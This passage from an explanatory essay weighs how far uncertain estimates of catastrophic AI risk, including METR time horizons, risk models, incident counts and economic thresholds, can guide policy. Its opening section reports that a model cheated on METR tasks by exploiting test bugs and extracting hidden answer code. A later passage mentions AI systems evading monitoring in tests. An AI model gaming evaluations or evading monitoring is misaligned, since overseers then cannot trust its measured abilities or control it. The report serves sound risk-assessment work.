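Researchers measure some things about AI that are relevant to Carlsmith's first step. One of the best known is METR's time horizon, an estimate of the length of software tasks that a system can complete. The figures below are for tasks that a system completes half the time, not 80% of the time as in the forecasting survey.

METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in these tests than any public model METR had tried with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or breaks the rules of the task instead of solving it as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

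The time horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts, as the following results from METR show.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The 95% interval for the standard method covers statistical uncertainty, and its upper end is about 3.5 times the estimate. The choice of scoring method adds a systematic uncertainty, because it can raise the estimate by a factor of at least 24, to nearly seven times the upper end of that interval. Discarding the attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most and makes the statistical uncertainty enormous.

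METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Although METR ran the evaluation independently, its agreement with OpenAI required the company's communications and legal staff to approve the post.

The best way to score cheating depends on what we want to know. A company that wants software written should count an answer obtained by cheating as a failure. But someone estimating the risk from AI may be more worried by a model that can find and exploit a weakness in its surroundings, so the standard method could mislead them.

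The problem extends beyond one model. METR's researchers described the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in the title of a November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Even a perfectly measured time horizon wouldn't be a probability. It could help us judge when AI systems will be able to do what Carlsmith's first step describes, but it would be little help in judging whether people could control those systems, or whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into something worse. Those two questions are the subject of Carlsmith's third and fifth steps, which have the lowest probabilities in his model, and nobody has an established way to measure either.

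### Recent risk models

Since 2025, several groups have tried to connect measurements like these to estimates of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first uses past cases and expert review to estimate how often criminals' attacks would succeed without AI. The researchers then choose tests of AI ability that seem relevant to each stage of an attack. They ask experts how much an AI with a given test score would help, and combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

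For example, suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks of one kind each year, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If experts think a new AI system would double the number of attacks and raise the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $60 million a year. We could later check these forecasts, at least roughly, against police reports and insurance claims.

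The experts supply the link between a test score and a success rate, so this model also relies on judgement. But they answer a narrow question about a kind of event that has happened many times. The model is limited to such events, so it estimates damage from cyberattacks and not p(doom). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the general approach, calls the quantitative modelling of AI risk "still in its infancy". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that researchers lack historical data, can't test AI systems under realistic enough conditions, and find it hard to model the links between steps.

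Jackson and colleagues discussed these problems at a workshop with 22 experts. They report that most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from security programs. Adding detail to a model makes such links harder to track, because five inputs have 10 possible pairs and ten inputs have 45.

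They also warn that a model covering only some of the ways AI could cause harm gives a lower bound, as Carlsmith said of his own. Such a figure could show that a risk is too high to accept, but not that a system is safe.

Some researchers have tried using language models in place of human experts, because experts are scarce and their time is expensive. Jackson and colleagues consider it obviously circular to ask AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems. The answers would also be hard to judge, since even human experts disagree.

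They are more hopeful about building several models with different assumptions. If two models give very different figures for the damage but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most, that agreement may be more useful than either figure. This fits the earlier evidence that people can rank risks without a stable sense of how large they are. But the models would need to be genuinely different, like the separate arguments for the safety of a collider.

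### Counting near misses

Nobody can test a model of extinction against past extinctions, but we might test parts of it against precursors, smaller events that could have led to something worse. Before *Challenger*, the erosion of rubber rings in the Shuttle's boosters was a precursor. NASA also knew how many times the Shuttle had flown, so its engineers could work out how often the rings eroded.

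The AI incidents that companies and journalists reported in 2026 are harder to use because outsiders usually don't know how many attempts were made. Five incidents would mean a failure rate of one in 200 if there were 1,000 attempts at a task, but one in 20 million if there were 100 million. METR can calculate how often a model cheats in METR's own tests because it knows how many attempts the model made, but ordinary users may give the model different tasks and instructions.

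The number of reported incidents could also rise while AI systems become more reliable. If reports increase from 5 to 20 a year while use grows from 1 million tasks to 10 million, the rate falls from 5 per million to 2 per million. The yearly danger may still have grown, because there are four times as many incidents that could escalate. We can assess that change from the yearly count alone, provided that people report incidents consistently.

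Incident reports probably don't give an accurate count of AI incidents. Jackson and colleagues say that companies tend to publicise successes more than failures, that near misses are poorly documented, and that databases of software weaknesses typically don't record whether an AI was involved. A sudden rise in reports might be due to more incidents, or just to more people looking for them.

To get from precursors to a catastrophe, we also need the probability that an incident turns into one:

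expected catastrophes per year = incidents per year × P(catastrophe | incident)

If 20 comparable incidents have happened without a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the last term is about 14%, by the same method that physicists use for proton decay. This rules out very little, since with 20 incidents a year, it allows anything from nearly three catastrophes a year, at 14% per incident, to one in 50 million years, at one in a billion, or even fewer. The incidents also aren't really comparable, because a more capable system might turn the same kind of failure into a much larger disaster.

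An incident can also change the risk it is used to measure. It may show that AI systems misbehave more readily than we thought, which is a reason to raise our estimates for Carlsmith's third and fourth steps. But Carlsmith expects such warnings to make companies and governments more careful, which would lower the probability of the later steps.

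## What can be decided with a number this uncertain?

We often act on a probability without knowing it precisely. If the chance of rain is between 40% and 90%, most of us would take an umbrella, and a better forecast wouldn't change our minds. Likewise, whether the disagreement about p(doom) matters depends on what someone proposes to do about the risk.

### When does the spread matter?

Suppose a precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of a risk p of losing something worth L. On average it prevents a loss of p × r × L, so it is worth taking if

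p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives

p > C / (r × L)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. We only need to know whether p is above or below it.

Imagine that the American government could spend $3 billion on testing advanced AI systems, and that this would remove a thousandth of the risk of human extinction from AI. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that price, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, and the threshold for the testing programme is

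$3 billion / (0.001 × $3,400 trillion) = 0.09%

Suppose the government could instead pause AI development, which would cost $2 trillion and remove a hundredth of the risk. The threshold for the pause is 5.9%. The table shows the average benefit of each policy under three estimates of p.

| Estimate of p | Testing programme (costs $3 billion) | Pause (costs $2 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $14 billion | $0.14 trillion |
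| 3% | $102 billion | $1.0 trillion |
| 15% | $510 billion | $5.1 trillion |

The first two estimates are close to the superforecasters' and AI experts' medians in the 2022 tournament. The third is close to the mean in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which covered a wider set of outcomes. Although the highest is nearly 40 times the lowest, the testing programme is worth its cost at all three, while the pause is worth its cost only at 15%.

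Whether the pause is justified depends just as much on r, the fraction of the risk it removes. If the pause removed a tenth of the risk instead of a hundredth, the threshold would fall to 0.6%, and the 3% estimate would be high enough to justify it too. If the pause increased the risk, perhaps by giving less careful developers time to catch up, r would be negative and the pause would not be justified at any value of p. People who publish a p(doom) rarely say how much any policy would change it.

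A government could also average the three estimates. With equal weights, the average is 6.1%, just above the threshold for the pause. If the government gave the highest estimate a weight of 30% and the others 35% each, the average would be 5.7%, just below it. Nobody could defend weights that exact, so averaging doesn't settle whether to pause.

### Thresholds before estimates

In *High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)*, the risk researcher Englander proposes that we first work out the thresholds at which our decision would change, then collect a plausible range of probabilities from experts, models and data. If our decision would be the same for every probability between 10% and 90%, and all plausible estimates fall in that range, we can stop there. If the plausible range crosses a threshold, we should ask whether more research is worthwhile, and then break the question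 into smaller ones, as Carlsmith did.

We can calculate the most that such research could be worth. Suppose the government gives the three estimates equal weight and could pay to learn which one is right. This information is worth nothing for the testing programme, because the government would go ahead with it whatever it learned. The pause is different. If the government had to decide without the information, it would pause and gain about $0.09 trillion on average. If it knew which estimate was right, it would pause only if the risk was 15%. There is a one in three chance of that, and the pause would then gain $3.1 trillion, so the average gain would be about $1.03 trillion. The information is therefore worth about $0.95 trillion.

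It isn't available, though, and the 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller study found no question that would come close to settling their disagreement by 2030.

Englander admits that choosing the thresholds is much harder than the rest of the procedure. It requires people to agree on what they would give up to reduce the risk, and they may disagree about that more than about the risk itself.

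### What economists have calculated

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied similar reasoning to public spending. He started with COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of a year's GDP in responding to it.

In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones gives no weight to future generations and finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP on the problem every year for ten years, or about $13,000 per person per year. The best amount is 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 0.5%, 23.2% if it is 2%, and zero if it is 0.1%.

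His approximate formula shows where spending starts to be worthwhile. It is when

p × 0.5 × 5 × 120 > 1

where 0.5 is the share of the risk that money can remove, 5 measures how effective a decade of spending is, and 120 is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of income. The threshold is 1/300, or about 0.3%. If spending were five times less effective, it would rise to about 1.7%. An estimate of 0.4% would justify some spending in the first case and none in the second, while estimates of 3% and 15% would justify it in both.

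Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2%. On average the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero. Both figures depend on the ranges he chose, and there is even less evidence about how much safety a dollar buys than about p. His results support spending more than a token amount if the risk is near 1% and money helps, but they can't show that either is true.

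Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asked a different question. If AI could make the economy grow by 30% a year instead of 1.75%, how large a risk of immediate extinction would be worth taking? They found that the answer depends on how much people benefit from becoming very rich. If every doubling of consumption helps people equally, however much they already have, a risk of 45% is acceptable. If the benefits level off towards a ceiling, the acceptable risk falls to 0.28%, or to about 0.001% if they level off faster. (These figures come from the paper's table and assume a discount rate of 3% a year. The text gives the middle one as 0.0028%, apparently by adding a percent sign to 0.0028.)

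Our three estimates, 0.4%, 3% and 15%, all lie between 0.28% and 45%. People who hold any of them should therefore agree that such an AI should be built under the first assumption and not under the other two. In this model the disagreement about p hardly matters, because the acceptable risk varies by a factor of about 40,000 depending on a value judgement. Growiec and Prettner prefer the assumptions with a ceiling, which fit most studies of how individuals treat risk, but they warn that nobody knows whether those studies apply to the survival of humanity.

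### Reasons that citizens can check

A calculation like this may persuade the person who makes it, but a government also has to answer to people who reject the inputs. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing "open" AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The ban would mainly hurt the companies and users who benefit from those models. If they asked why, the government would have to explain the probability behind the policy, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody could do.

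They don't object to a company using such forecasts for its own decisions. Their argument is about power over other people, so it would still apply if a forecast happened to be right. A judge shouldn't convict on a hunch, even if the judge's hunches are usually correct, because the defendant can't examine or answer them.

Defenders of forecasting reply that governments can't avoid probabilities, because choosing any policy means assuming something about how likely the danger is. In our example, a government that accepts the other figures but refuses to fund the testing programme is acting as if p were below 0.09%. A politician who calls the risk "negligible" is also making an estimate, but nobody can check it or compare it with other estimates.

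Narayanan and Kapoor recount that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times higher than the figure they would call techno-optimist, which puts their own cut-off near 0.015%. They tell the story to show that people interpret the same number very differently. But if Khan hadn't given a number, we wouldn't know that her idea of a techno-optimist differs from theirs by a factor of about a thousand.

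The reply shows that numbers can make an assumption visible, but not that the assumption is justified. A government that announced "we are imposing this rule because p is 3%" would still owe the public its reasons, which a p(doom) can summarise but not replace. Those reasons could be things that citizens can examine, such as tests in which AI systems evaded monitoring and an argument for why that is dangerous.

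### Does unreliability favour doing nothing?

If the estimates are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, they can't support a confident claim that the risk is either high or low.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they think people who use high estimates to argue for restrictions have the burden of proof. This is a rule about what to do when the evidence is poor, and it doesn't make a low estimate more likely to be correct.

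Some areas of policy put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. A company has to show that a new drug is safe enough before selling it, for example, and regulators don't have to prove first that it is dangerous. People who think AI developers are imposing a risk on others without their agreement will want a similar rule for AI, while people who see AI mainly as software, or as a form of speech, will want the government to justify any interference. A better estimate of p(doom) can't settle which rule should apply.

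The essay also claims more than its argument supports: that restricting AI development is not only unnecessary but likely to increase existential risk. A reader asked in the comments how anyone could be confident of this if the risk can't be estimated. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim in a later essay. They may have good reasons for it, but the unreliability of p(doom) isn't one, because if we can't estimate p(doom), we will usually find it hard to estimate how a policy would change it.

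### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Blaise Pascal, a 17th-century mathematician, argued that we should believe in God even if God's existence is unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in some arguments about AI. If extinction is infinitely bad, the threshold C / (r × L) is zero, so any precaution is worth any price unless p is exactly zero.

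But an infinite loss makes it impossible to choose between policies. Suppose a pause has a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction and a one in a trillion chance of causing it, perhaps by delaying a technology that would have stopped an asteroid. The expected benefit and the expected harm are then both infinite, and the pause's net value is undefined because infinity minus infinity is undefined.

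A finite but enormous loss causes a milder version of the problem. At the college graduates' lower estimate, 1 in 30 million, our $3 billion testing programme would be worth only about $113,000. We could still justify it by making the loss, L, about 26,000 times larger, which means counting about 9 trillion people, most of whom haven't been born. The decision would then depend on an unpredictable future population as well as a probability that nobody knows how to elicit.

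An estimate of 0.4% doesn't have this problem. It is a chance of 1 in 250, and homeowners insure against risks of about that size. The calculations for the testing programme and the pause counted only Americans alive today, so a person can reject Pascal's reasoning and still find some precautions worthwhile.

British safety regulators require companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Roughly, a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends this principle for AI, because even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity in a standard risk assessment look infinite. The principle limits what a tiny chance of a huge loss can justify, but someone still has to judge what is disproportionate.

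### Choosing without a single number

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where we can measure the chances, and uncertainty, where we can't. His example of risk was a champagne maker whose bottles sometimes burst. No one knows which ones will, but the share that burst is nearly constant, so the maker can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost. A person deciding whether to start an unusual business has no such share to rely on. In Knight's terms, most experimentalists would call AI extinction an uncertainty.

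Whether or not AI doom can be given a probability, a government that cannot agree on one number can look for a policy that does acceptably well across the whole range of estimates. Researchers call this approach decision making under deep uncertainty.

A simple version is to accept only policies that are worth their cost under every estimate. The testing programme passes, and the pause fails at 0.4% and 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. The same commenter replied that such policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. Our testing programme isn't, because it would only reduce a 15% risk to 14.985%.

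Another method is to choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best available policy if a particular estimate is right. Suppose the government can choose only one option.

| Option | Regret at 0.4% | Regret at 3% | Regret at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0.01 trillion | $0.10 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| Testing programme | 0 | 0 | $2.6 trillion |
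| Pause | $1.9 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 0 |

The pause has the smallest maximum regret, $1.9 trillion, although two of the three estimates count against it. Lowering the top estimate from 15% to 10% reduces the testing programme's maximum regret to $1.1 trillion, making the programme the better choice. The method avoids choosing a single probability, but its result depends heavily on the highest estimate, so anyone who could add a higher one to the list could change the policy.

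### How official documents handle the risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent official review of the evidence. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on it. The report doesn't recommend particular policies. Bengio chaired it, Kapoor helped to write it, and Hinton and Narayanan were senior advisers. People with very different views on p(doom) could therefore contribute to one description of the evidence.

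Bengio and colleagues tell policymakers to prepare for a loss of control over AI "whose likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a lawyers' summary, notes that experts disagree widely about the likelihood. The review describes an "evidence dilemma", a threshold problem stated without numbers, in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

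Bengio and colleagues say it is also difficult to judge when the chance of an AI system undermining human control is high enough to justify compulsory safeguards. In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed assessing loss-of-control risk as a research topic.

Regulators of older technologies set numerical limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites an American aviation limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic failures. For British nuclear plants, it cites 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as the level a plant should at least meet, and 1 in a million as an objective.

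We can put p(doom) on the same scale by converting it to an annual risk. If the risk is constant from 2022 to 2100, the AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600 per year and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000. The superforecasters' figure would meet the less strict nuclear level but exceed the objective by a factor of about 50. Even these limits are too lenient for AI, because a nuclear accident wouldn't kill everyone. Kent's limit for extinction was about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and even LeCun's estimate is far above it.

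Aviation regulators can set a limit of 1 catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours because engineers can calculate whether an aircraft meets it. Engineers measure how often individual parts fail and use those rates to calculate the risk to the whole aircraft, much as reactor engineers do for a plant. Flight testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure to establish the limit at 95% confidence. Nobody can yet divide an AI system into parts with known failure rates, so regulators would have no way to check whether it met a legal limit of 1 in a billion.

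AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, as Ziosi and colleagues report. For example, a company might promise extra safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Outsiders can test for that ability without agreeing on a p(doom), but somebody still has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to require extra safeguards.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises developers for relying on thresholds that nobody can verify, when society has never agreed on how much risk from AI it will accept. It contrasts this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who asked how safe is safe enough. In 1969 Starr estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times larger when they choose them, as skiers do, than when others impose them. Most people have no say in whether a company builds advanced AI, so by this standard the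 acceptable risk would be very low.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds useful precedents in aviation, medicine and nuclear power but no single method that suits every industry. It suggests that subjective probabilities could help express the uncertainty when experts disagree about how likely a harm is.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has described a scheme that would give such probabilities legal force. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each AI company, and the government would cap it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes figures from the group's worked example. In that example, three companies racing at full speed have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the scheme lowers this to about 40%. If the chance at full speed were 25%, the same proportional cut in the underlying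 hazard would lower it to about 10%. These figures are assumptions chosen to illustrate the scheme, not estimates.

Under such a cap, disagreement between assessors would matter a great deal. If the limit were 1% and three assessors judged the same company's risk to be 0.4%, 3% and 15%, the company could continue under the first assessor but would have to stop under the other two. A company that could choose its assessor would have a reason to pick the first.
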